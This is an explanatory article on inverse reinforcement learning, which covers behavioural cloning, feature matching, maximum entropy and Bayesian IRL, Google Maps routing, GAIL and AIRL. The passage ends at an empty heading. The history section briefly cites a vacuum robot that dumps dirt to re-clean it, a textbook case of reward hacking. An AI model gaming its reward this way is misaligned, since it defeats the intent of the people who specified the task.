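# Learning reward functions from demonstrations and controlling how strongly they shape behaviour

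## Rewards, policies and demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from a record of someone's behaviour, a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is a rule that gives better situations or actions higher scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with such a rule and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, list uses from predicting taxi routes to teaching a remote-controlled helicopter an expert pilot's manoeuvres. The same ideas are now used to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. In many of these uses, engineers then train a machine to score highly on the inferred reward, and they have to decide how strongly it should pursue a high score.

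### States, actions and returns

Suppose a driver goes to the same office every morning. The state is everything that affects the driver's next choice, such as the junction, the time and perhaps the traffic. An action is the road the driver takes out of the junction. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. If the driver takes the motorway eight mornings in ten and the back road on the other two, the policy at that junction is 80% motorway and 20% back road. The reward is a score for each step, such as minus one for every minute on the road and minus five for a toll. The researcher isn't given these numbers, and the driver may not know them either.

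The return adds up the rewards of the whole trip, counting later ones for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on, and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the motorway takes 10 minutes and then has an 18-minute queue, while the back road takes 15 minutes and then another 11. With γ = 1 the returns are −28 and −26, so the back road is better. With γ = 0.5 they are −19 and −20.5, so the motorway is better, because the second step, which includes its queue, counts for only half. An optimal policy earns the highest possible expected return from every state. The states, actions, rewards, discount factor and probabilities of moving from one state to the next together form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action.

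A language model fits the same scheme. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat the text so far as the state and the next token, a word or piece of a word, as the action. Each transition appends the token to the text. A discount below 1 favours short answers. The reward is missing, because the process of producing text doesn't determine which answers are better. It is often more convenient to use a coarser description, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action.

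A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, such as junction, road, junction, road, office. It contains no rewards. For a language model, a demonstration is a prompt and an expert's response. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the US capital with the answer "Washington, DC", and notes that the expert is sometimes another, stronger model. The person or system that produced the demonstration is the demonstrator, and the system that trains on it is the learner.

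### Copying actions or inferring a reward

The direct way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy π to predict the recorded action in each recorded state. Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in state s. The trained policy can be run as it is. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a language model on expert responses is the same calculation.

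IRL outputs a reward function, which cannot control a car by itself, so a second stage has to turn it into a policy, by planning on a map or by trial and error. IRL therefore takes more computation than copying the demonstrations directly, and Arora and Doshi list the growth of computation with problem size among its main difficulties. Researchers have accepted the extra computation because of what happens when a policy copied directly from demonstrations goes wrong halfway through a task, and what happens when the task changes.

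### Errors that compound

A policy trained by behavioural cloning learns only from states that the demonstrator visited. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, after which the robot faces scenes that no demonstration contains. The robot is then more likely to make another error, which takes it even further from the demonstrated states.

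Suppose a task has T steps and the clone errs with probability ε at each step, as measured on the demonstrator's states. In the worst case, the clone never recovers from its first error and gets every remaining step wrong. That first error can occur at any of the T steps and lead to up to T mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes grows like T²ε. If the clone behaved as well off the demonstrator's path as on it, the expected number would be Tε. With 50 steps and ε = 0.001, T²ε is 2.5 mistakes and Tε is 0.05. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), proposed a remedy called DAgger, for "dataset aggregation", and tested it on steering a car in a racing game. The learner acts, the expert labels the states it reaches with the right action, and training repeats on the enlarged dataset. Where a wrong action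 is recoverable, this reduces the growth in mistakes from quadratic to linear in T.

The drift is clear in coding agents, language models that fix software bugs over as many as 80 turns of reading files, editing and running tests. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found that a student model's runs moved further from its expert's as the task went on. In one run the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, until the expert model took over and fixed it. Training on runs that the student began and the expert finished raised the success rate by 14% for a smaller model and 13% for a larger one, relative to plain imitation. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, let student and teacher alternate at random within a run and beat the best competing method by 3.9 and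 3.6 percentage points at two model sizes. That method also trained on the student's own runs, so the margin is weak evidence of how much cloning itself hurts performance.

The quadratic bound is a worst case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss above can do much better. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner uses one policy throughout that is flexible enough to represent the demonstrator's exactly, the reward lost grows only linearly with task length. If the total reward at stake is also fixed, the reward lost need not grow at all. In their experiments, clones of a simulated walker and an Atari player did no worse on longer tasks. However, it is a strong assumption that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly when the demonstrator is a person.

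The problem is worse for robots, because steering angles and joint torques are continuous and a copied action is never exactly right. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that for smooth, simple policies the error can grow exponentially with task length, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. More complex policies, or demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states, can avoid this growth. The result applies to every method that learns only from recordings, including IRL if the learner never acts in the environment. Inferring a reward is therefore not enough to prevent these errors. Much of the benefit that people attribute to the reward comes from the second stage, where the learner practises in the environment and experiences the consequences of its own mistakes.

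Cloned robots also fail for reasons other than compounding errors. They often do better when they carry out a burst of actions before looking again, and the standard explanation was that fewer decisions leave fewer chances to drift. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on a simulated furniture-assembly task. Measures against compounding errors had much less effect on the advantage of acting in bursts than replacing the demonstrator with one that acted only on the current scene. Human demonstrators remember what they did a few seconds ago, while most cloned policies get only the last frame or two.

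### Why a reward might carry over

If the motorway closes, the cloned policy still gives it an 80% probability, and its training included nothing about the side streets. A reward of minus one per minute and minus five per toll ranks every remaining route, including those the driver never took, provided the learner has a map. Arora and Doshi make this case for transferring rewards, writing that even a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless, while the reward stays the same or only needs extending to the new states. This works only if the inferred reward reflects what the driver cares about. A reward for being on a motorway might fit the same record of mornings, but it would be useless for choosing a route during the closure.

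The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the case for transfer when he posed the problem in 1998, and he also had models of human and animal behaviour in mind. Control theorists had asked a similar question since the 1960s. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which gave three methods and described the set of all rewards under which an observed policy is optimal, a set that turned out to be awkwardly large. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published by Abbeel and Ng in 2004, noted that people can demonstrate driving far more easily than they can write down how to trade off its aims. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people actually intend, had a related worry about rewards written by hand. If a vacuum robot is rewarded for every bit of dirt it cleans up, its best policy is to dump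 the dirt out and clean it up again. Russell became the best-known advocate of having machines learn human values from human behaviour, so that nobody has to specify those values correctly in advance.

### The exponential rule

With a reward in hand, a learner could simply take whatever action scores highest. Designers often prefer to hold it near a policy they already have some trust in, the reference policy. For a language model this is typically the model after SFT. Holding it near requires a measure of distance, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

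KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between the learner's probability of an action and the reference's, averaged over the actions the learner takes. It is zero if the two policies are identical. Suppose the reference is the driver's policy of taking the motorway 80% of the time and the back road 20%. A learner that takes them 60% and 40% of the time has a divergence of about 0.10, and one at 10% and 90% has a divergence of about 1.15. If the learner gives any probability to an action that the reference never takes, the divergence is infinite.

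The learner then maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. The best policy for this objective has an exact form, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues take over from economists' models of choice:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here x is the state or prompt and y is a possible action or response. π_ref(y | x) is the probability the reference policy gives to y, and r(x, y) is the reward. The KL coefficient β is a positive number that sets how strongly the objective penalises departures from the reference. Because of the exponential function exp, equal increases in reward multiply the probability by equal factors. Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

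Substituting the formula for π_best into the objective, which is expected reward minus β times the divergence from π_ref, gives β·log Z(x) minus β times the divergence from π_best. The first term does not depend on the learner's policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the learner's policy matches π_best, so π_best maximises the objective.

If the driver's habit is the reference, the reward for the back road is one point higher and β = 1, the odds of taking the back road rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and its probability rises from 20% to about 40%. At β = 0.5, the probability would reach 65%. This is easy to calculate for two roads, but for a language model Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which no computer can carry out, so in practice training only approximates the rule.

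### Strength enters twice

The second stage has β. The first stage, in which the researcher infers the reward, has a strength setting of its own, and it is easier to overlook. Real drivers sometimes take the worse road. To learn from them, the researcher has to assume in advance how reliably reward leads to action, and the common assumption is again exponential:

P(a | s) = exp( α · r(s, a) ) / Σ exp( α · r(s, b) )

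The sum runs over all the actions b available to the demonstrator, and in multi-step tasks the expected return replaces r. The rationality coefficient α measures how reliably the demonstrator picks higher-scoring actions. If two roads differ in reward by one point, a driver with α = 0 chooses at random, one with α = 1 takes the better road 73% of the time, and one with α = 3 takes it 95% of the time. Maximum entropy IRL, a standard method for fitting a reward, is based on this model.

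The value assumed for α affects how strongly the learned reward shapes behaviour, even when β is fixed. Suppose the driver takes the back road on 73% of recorded mornings. A researcher who assumes α = 1 infers a reward gap of one point, while one who assumes α = 2 infers half a point, because a more reliable driver would choose the back road that often with a smaller gap. If two learners use these rewards with β = 0.5 and a reference policy that chooses each road equally often, the first takes the back road 88% of the time and the second 73%.

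The literature is harder to follow because it uses the letter β both for the demonstrator's rationality and for how strongly the reward shapes the learner's policy. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use β for the demonstrator's rationality and mention in a footnote that others write α or 1/β. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses β for the rationality of people who compare responses. Zeng, Viano and colleagues use one formula, with the same β, for both the learner's best policy and the choices in the demonstrations.

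| Work | What β stands for | Effect of a larger β | Symbol from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | Demonstrator's rationality | Choices follow reward more closely | α |
| *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Rationality of the person comparing | Choices follow reward more closely | α |
| Zeng, Viano and colleagues | Price of leaving the reference policy | Reward acts more weakly | β |
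| Sun and van der Schaar | Multiplier on the reward | Reward acts more strongly | 1/β |
| Li and colleagues | Chance that the teacher takes a turn while the learner gathers data | More turns by the teacher | none |

From here on, α describes the demonstrator and β describes the learner. A larger α means we assume a more reliable demonstrator. A larger β keeps the learner closer to its reference policy, and 1/β is the strength of the reward.

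## Fitting a reward by matching what demonstrators do

The earliest IRL algorithms assumed that the demonstrator's policy was optimal and looked for rewards under which it would be. Suppose a driver always takes the back road, which takes 26 minutes, and never the motorway, which takes 28, and the reward is some number w for each minute of driving. The back road is optimal if 26w is at least as large as 28w, which is true whenever w is zero or negative. So we can't tell from these choices whether the driver dislikes long trips or doesn't care about time at all.

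### Making the demonstrated policy optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell wrote an inequality like this for every state and every action that the demonstrator passed over. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the general form:

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state. P* is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the demonstrator acts as usual, and Pₐ is the same table for someone who takes action a instead. I is the identity matrix, and multiplying R by (I − γP*)⁻¹ gives the expected return from each state under the demonstrator's policy. For each state, the left side is therefore proportional to the return the demonstrator would lose by taking action a once and then going back to the usual policy. The policy is optimal if no single departure of this kind would increase the return.

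The inequalities are linear in R, so linear programming, a standard method, can solve them quickly. But setting every reward to zero also satisfies them, because the left side is then zero and all behaviour is equally good. Parr (2024) notes in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a university lecture, that this works for any demonstrated policy.

Ng and Russell avoid the zero reward by choosing, among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, the one with the largest gap between the demonstrated action and the next best. In the driver's case the gap is −2w, which grows without limit as w becomes more negative, so the method also limits the size of rewards. With w between −1 and 1, the answer is −1. The method also subtracts a penalty, λ times the total size of the rewards, so that only a few states have a nonzero reward. If λ is above 2 in this example, the penalty exceeds the gap for any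 nonzero w, and the best answer is zero again.

These are heuristics, as Ng and Russell acknowledged. Nothing about a driver implies that the gap between the best road and the second best is as large as possible. Assuming the driver is optimal is a bigger problem. If the driver takes the motorway on some mornings and the back road on others, both must be optimal, so 26w must equal 28w, which is true only if the reward per minute, w, is zero.

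### Matching feature expectations

Often the researcher has only some recorded trips and doesn't know what the demonstrator would do elsewhere. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to do as well as the demonstrator in this situation without identifying the reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

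The feature map φ lists measured properties of a state. For a car, one feature might be 1 if it has just hit something and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 if it is in the middle lane. The weights w are unknown. Because the reward is a weighted sum, so is the expected return:

expected return of π = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The feature expectations μ(π) are the average totals of each feature that a policy π collects, with later amounts discounted. If the learner's feature expectations equal the demonstrator's, the two have the same expected return whatever weights the reward gives the features. If their feature expectations are at most ε apart, their expected returns differ by at most ε, provided that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

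The algorithm finds such a learner in a loop:

1. Average the features over the demonstrations, then choose any policy to start with and work out its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise find the optimal policy for those weights, work out its feature expectations, and return to step 2.

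At the end, the designer can pick one policy from the collection or mix several by choosing one at random at the start of each trip. Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler version of step 2, in which the weight on each feature is the demonstrator's amount of that feature minus the amount in the learner's current mixture.

Suppose that of 100 drivers with the same start and destination, 70 take route A, 20 take route B and 10 take route C. Each route has one feature, which equals 1 if the trip uses that route. The learner uses the simpler version and starts by always taking A.

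| Round | Weights on A, B and C | Best route under these weights | Learner's mixture afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | B | 75% A, 25% B |
| 2 | −0.05, −0.05, 0.10 | C | 68% A, 23% B, 9% C |
| 3 | 0.02, −0.03, 0.01 | None needed if ε = 0.05 | Unchanged |

After two new policies, the mixture is close to what the drivers do. However, the weights do not describe what drivers want, because in each round they only correct the learner's current error. They favour B in the first round and C in the second, and the last set ranks C above B, although twice as many drivers take B. Abbeel and Ng noted that their guarantee depends on matching the features, not on recovering the true reward. This may not matter to a company that wants to copy the drivers on the same roads, but one that wants a reward to reuse on a new map should not take it from the last round of this loop.

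The guarantee also covers the amount of data. To come within ε of the demonstrator's return with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have m demonstrations, where

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

and k is the number of features. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in grid worlds with 64 features. For that many, about 100,000 demonstrations are enough to be 95% sure of coming within a tenth of the largest possible return. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a bigger map needs no more demonstrations if the features stay the same. If the true reward depends on something that the features leave out, the extra loss is at most proportional to the size of the omitted part.

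### Choosing among the matches

Many mixtures of routes can match the same features. Suppose route A takes 20 minutes, B takes 25 and C takes 35, and total minutes is the only feature. The 100 drivers average 22.5 minutes. A learner that splits its trips evenly between A and B also averages 22.5, and so does one that takes A on five trips in six and C on the rest.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the choice using a principle from statistical physics. Of all the distributions over routes that match the demonstrators' average features, they took the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability most evenly. Any other distribution would favour some routes for reasons the averages don't support. In the example, maximum entropy gives A 63%, B 30% and C 7%.

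The resulting distribution always has an exponential form:

P(path) = exp( w · f(path) ) / Z(w)

Here f(path) is the total of each feature along the path, and Z(w) is again the sum of the numerators. This is the exponential rule for demonstrators with α = 1, applied to whole paths instead of single actions. Paths with equal reward are equally likely. In the example, w is −0.15 per minute. The mixed record forced the reward to zero under Ng and Russell's condition, but it is no longer a problem here, because a driver who cares about time can still sometimes take the slower road.

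To fit the weights, the researcher makes the recorded paths as probable as possible. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

L(w) = w · f̄ − log Z(w)

where f̄ is the demonstrators' average feature total. The slope of log Z(w) is the average feature total of paths drawn from the model, so the gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest, is a simple subtraction:

gradient = f̄ − Σ P(path) · f(path)

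This is the demonstrators' average features minus the learner's. If the demonstrators drive more motorway miles than the learner, the weight on motorway miles goes up. The fitting stops when the two averages are equal, so the result has the same guarantee as Abbeel and Ng's. On a road network, where a given turn always leads to the same road, L has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

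When each route has its own feature again and all three rewards are zero, the learner takes each route a third of the time, and the gradient is 0.37 for A, −0.13 for B and −0.23 for C. A step of size one in that direction raises A's share from 33% to 46%. Further steps bring the shares to 70%, 20% and 10%, where the gradient is zero. For three routes, the rewards can also be calculated directly. In the model, A is seven times as likely as C only if A's reward is higher by log 7, or 1.95, and B is twice as likely as C only if B's reward is higher by log 2, or 0.69. Adding the same number to all three rewards changes no probability, so one of them is conventionally set to zero. With C's reward at zero, the inferred rewards are 1.95 for A and 0.69 for B.

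The separate rewards for A, B and C reproduce the record exactly, while the reward of −0.15 per minute predicts that 63% of drivers take A instead of the recorded 70%. But if the city opens a route D that takes 22 minutes, the per-minute reward predicts that 32% of drivers will use it, whereas the separate rewards can't be used to predict D's share.

### Why every step needs a forward solution

The learner's average features depend on what someone with the current weights would do. Working that out is the ordinary forward problem of going from a reward to behaviour, and it has to be solved again whenever the weights change. Abbeel and Ng's loop requires the same work in its fourth step, which finds an optimal policy for each new set of weights. With three routes, the calculation takes a line of arithmetic. But a trip with 20 junctions and two choices at each has more than a million possible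 routes, and listing them all soon becomes impossible as junctions are added.

Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every route by making two passes over the road network. The backward pass works outwards from the destination. At each junction, it adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue, using the totals already computed for neighbouring junctions. The probability of taking a turn is that turn's share of the junction's total. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each road. Multiplying each road's features by its expected visits and summing over all roads gives the learner's average feature counts.

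The passes run for a fixed number of steps, so they only approximate trips of unlimited length. When actions have random outcomes, the method also assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced an exact algorithm and found that it learned rewards better than approximate algorithms did. For a robot with many joints or for a language model, nobody can solve the forward problem fully after each change to the reward, so methods for those systems, including those that use a discriminator, update the policy only partway before adjusting the reward again.

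Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, tracked by GPS for 12 weeks and over 100,000 miles. The road network had more than 300,000 segments. The reward used 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. To save time, they fitted it over a set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

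| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected speed | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Exponential rule at each turn | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Much like Ng and Russell's method, maximum margin planning looks for a reward under which the recorded route beats all others by a margin. It has trouble when no single reward makes the recorded behaviour clearly best, which is common with real drivers. Learning any reward from the taxi drivers helped a good deal, and the choice of algorithm mattered less, since the improvement over the fastest route is much larger than that over the best rival IRL method.

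### A distribution over rewards

So far each method has returned one reward, or one set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), argued that a typical record contains too little information for a single answer, and returned a probability for every candidate reward instead:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) · P(a₁ | s₁, R) · P(a₂ | s₂, R) · …

The prior P(R) is how plausible the reward R is before any data. Each other factor is the probability that a demonstrator with reward R would take the recorded action. The exponential rule, with rationality coefficient α, gives this probability based on the return from taking that action and then acting optimally. The posterior is the product of the prior and these factors, rescaled so that the probabilities over rewards add up to one.

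The prior can encode knowledge about the task. A Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, is suitable if most states probably have no reward. If the task is to reach a goal, a prior that favours very low and very high rewards is better. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior when the demonstrator is optimal and the whole policy is known.

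With 100 drivers, α = 1 and a flat prior, the best estimate of the gap in reward between A and B is about 1.25, with a 95% credible interval from 0.8 to 1.8. With only ten drivers, split 7, 2 and 1, maximum entropy IRL would return the same rewards of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. But the 95% credible interval for the gap would widen to about −0.1 to 3.4, so B might be slightly better than A.

For most tasks nobody can write down the posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled from it with PolicyWalk. This algorithm starts from a random reward and repeatedly proposes a small change, which it accepts or rejects based on how probable the new reward is relative to the current one. Calculating this relative probability requires the optimal returns under the new reward, so the forward problem must be solved again at every step. PolicyWalk reduces the work by keeping the current optimal policy and checking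 whether it is still optimal after the change. If it isn't, a few rounds of improvement usually make it optimal again.

Maximising expected return doesn't require the whole posterior. Ramachandran and Amir showed that the best policy is the one that is optimal for the average of the sampled rewards. In simulated tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered both rewards and policies much more accurately than Ng and Russell's. But the demonstrators were deliberately imperfect, which put Ng and Russell's algorithm at a disadvantage because it assumes optimal behaviour. One demonstrator had stopped learning early, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

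Later methods reduced the computation required. Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used a gradient to search for the single most probable reward, which saves time but loses information about uncertainty. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) kept the full posterior, using a sampler whose steps need much less computation than PolicyWalk's. The sampler scaled better on tasks with discrete states and also worked on continuous ones.

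Ziebart and colleagues objected to a side effect of applying the exponential rule at each turn. Suppose a driver can take route 3 from the first junction or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2, and all three routes are equally good. The two turns at the first junction are then equally good, so the Bayesian model gives route 3 a probability of 50% and the other routes 25% each. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a third. In the Bayesian model, a route can lose probability just because it passes more junctions, and the best route may not be the most likely one. Drivers may have the same bias. A driver who plans only the next few turns might behave somewhere between the two models, and Google's engineers later built an algorithm on that idea.

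### Routes in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward to 110 million trips by people navigating with the app, and kept another 10 million for validation. The road network had 200 million states, and they believed their study was the largest published on IRL in a real setting.

A reward suits route planning better than a policy, because a policy needs a separate set of turns for every destination, while one reward for each road segment serves all destinations. Google can compute the rewards once, store them, and answer each request with a fast search for the highest-scoring route.

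The most detailed reward they tried had two parts. A small neural network scored each segment from features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. The (other) part was a separate adjustable number for each segment in the world, which was added to the network's score. These numbers made up nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters. Training penalised large adjustments, so that a segment would get one only if it was needed to match the demonstrated trips. The gradient was still a difference between the demonstrators' road use and the learner's, passed back through the network. To make the problem manageable, the engineers divided the world into regions, trained a reward for each, and merged stretches of road where drivers have no choice of route. Merging and similar compression made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on the routes.

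Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP) has a setting H for how many steps ahead the modelled driver weighs up all the possible routes. Beyond H steps, the driver follows the single best route, which a standard shortest-path search finds with little compute. RHIP becomes maximum entropy IRL when H is unlimited, the Bayesian model when H is 1, and maximum margin planning when H is 0. The best results came at H = 10, where training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy. A finite H also avoids a failure that affected the maximum entropy runs. When the penalty for each segment is close to zero, long winding routes are so numerous that together they outweigh the direct ones, Z becomes infinite, and the modelled driver never arrives.

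The engineers counted a suggested route as correct only if it matched the real trip exactly. They compared methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo and Syracuse, then trained the best one on data from the whole world.

| Source of the suggested route | Driving, nine areas | Two-wheelers, nine areas | Driving, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% | 38.9% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.8% |
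| Maximum entropy, linear reward | 45.2% | 49.1% | Not trained |
| Maximum entropy, detailed reward | 50.1% | 54.9% | Not trained |
| RHIP, detailed reward | 50.3% | 55.6% | 49.6% |

Barnes and colleagues report these gains as 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers, relative to the hand-tuned penalties. In absolute terms, the worldwide driving model matched about seven more trips per hundred, and half of all trips still didn't follow the suggested route. The two-wheeler figure comes only from the nine areas.

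With this much data, the expressiveness of the reward mattered far more than the choice of algorithm used to fit it. Replacing a linear reward with the detailed one, while keeping the maximum entropy algorithm, added nearly five percentage points for driving. RHIP beat the next-best IRL method by about 0.2 points for both kinds of vehicle, and neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, although the test was conservative.

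The adjustments for single segments also corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google had marked a road as private because of a gate, and sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through. The fitted reward gave that segment a large positive adjustment, so the recommended route changed to go through the gate. Barnes (2023) reported in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that the model improved routes in live experiments with users, but gave no figures for those experiments.

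A correction like the one in Nottingham fixes one place and cannot carry over to a road that no one has driven. Each regional model also did worse when the engineers tried it in other regions. The travellers in the data could see the app's directions, and some presumably took a road because Google Maps had suggested it, so the fitted reward may partly reflect the app's earlier advice. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, but still expected the model to learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want.

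## Learning a reward by telling demonstrations from imitations

Route planners can fit a reward because they have a map and a list of features. Nobody has such a map for a humanoid robot or a language model, and it is hard to list the features that make a gait or an answer good. Adversarial methods avoid both problems by training a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. The learner gets a higher reward when the discriminator rates its behaviour as more likely to be the demonstrator's.

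### The adversarial loop

The best-known version is GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. GAIL repeats four steps:

1. Run the learner's current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that its output D(s, a), the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator, rises on the demonstrations and falls on the learner's record.
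3. Give the learner a reward of −log(1 − D(s, a)) at each step, and improve its policy slightly by reinforcement learning.
4. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

(Ho and Ermon instead define D as the probability that the learner produced the behaviour and treat log D as a cost, which is equivalent.) The policy update limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies because a reward signal estimated from a few runs is noisy.

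For a given learner, the ideal discriminator is

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / ( ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a) )

where ρ_E and ρ_π are how often the demonstrator and the learner take action a in state s. Take again the 100 drivers who split 70, 20 and 10 between routes A, B and C, and a learner that starts by choosing evenly.

| Route | Drivers | Learner | Ideal D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 33% | 0.68 | 1.13 |
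| B | 20% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| C | 10% | 33% | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The learner shifts towards A. If it took A every time, D for A would fall to 0.41, while D for the other routes would rise to 1 and their reward would grow without limit. The two networks can reach equilibrium only when the learner's shares are also 70%, 20% and 10%. Ho and Ermon proved that with an ideal discriminator the learner minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A learner that matched only the drivers' average travel time would not minimise it.

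They tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. Using GAIL, the humanoid did as well as the demonstrator with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, moving a simple arm to a target. GAIL saves demonstrations, but it needed about as much interaction with the simulator as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true reward, and that much interaction would be hard to collect on a physical robot. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) aimed to reduce this interaction and to correct a bias in the reward. This reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so a learner can earn more just by making the task last longer.

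### Recovering a reward that lasts

When GAIL succeeds, D is 0.5 everywhere, and every route in the example has the same reward of 0.69. A new learner trained on that reward would not learn to prefer any route. A discriminator from earlier in training is no better, because it reflects how the learner at that stage differed from the drivers, much like the weights in Abbeel and Ng's loop. For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not consider GAIL fully a form of IRL.

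Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward survives. Their method, AIRL, builds in the learner's own action probabilities, which are known:

D(s, a) = exp( f(s, a) ) / ( exp( f(s, a) ) + π(a | s) )

Training adjusts only f. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). D still ends at 0.5, but now only when exp(f) equals the learner's probability, which by then is also the demonstrator's. For the three routes, f ends at the logarithms of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding a constant to all three so that C's value is zero gives 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the same rewards as maximum entropy IRL.

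In a task with several steps, this f is still tied to the place where the learner trained. It measures how good an action is compared with the demonstrator's prospects in that state, and those depend on the surroundings. If a wall blocks the right-hand path, f rewards going left, and continues to do so after someone moves the wall. So Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

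Here s′ is the next state, h accounts for how promising each state is, and g is the reward to keep. They proved that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, under three conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state. An action taken in a given state must always lead to the same next state. Any two states must also be connected by a chain of states in which each neighbouring pair can be reached in one step from some common state. The first condition excludes some of the taxi drivers' rewards, such as a dislike of hard left turns, which depends on the action.

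Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. The altered robot learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs when trained on the AIRL reward, and scored 130. It scored −59 with the policy GAIL had learned before the change and 316 when trained on the true reward, so the AIRL reward carried over, but far from perfectly. Making g depend only on the state can also hurt performance where nothing has changed. On a simulated running task, AIRL scored 892 with this restriction and 1,840 without it.

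### A critic that compares answers

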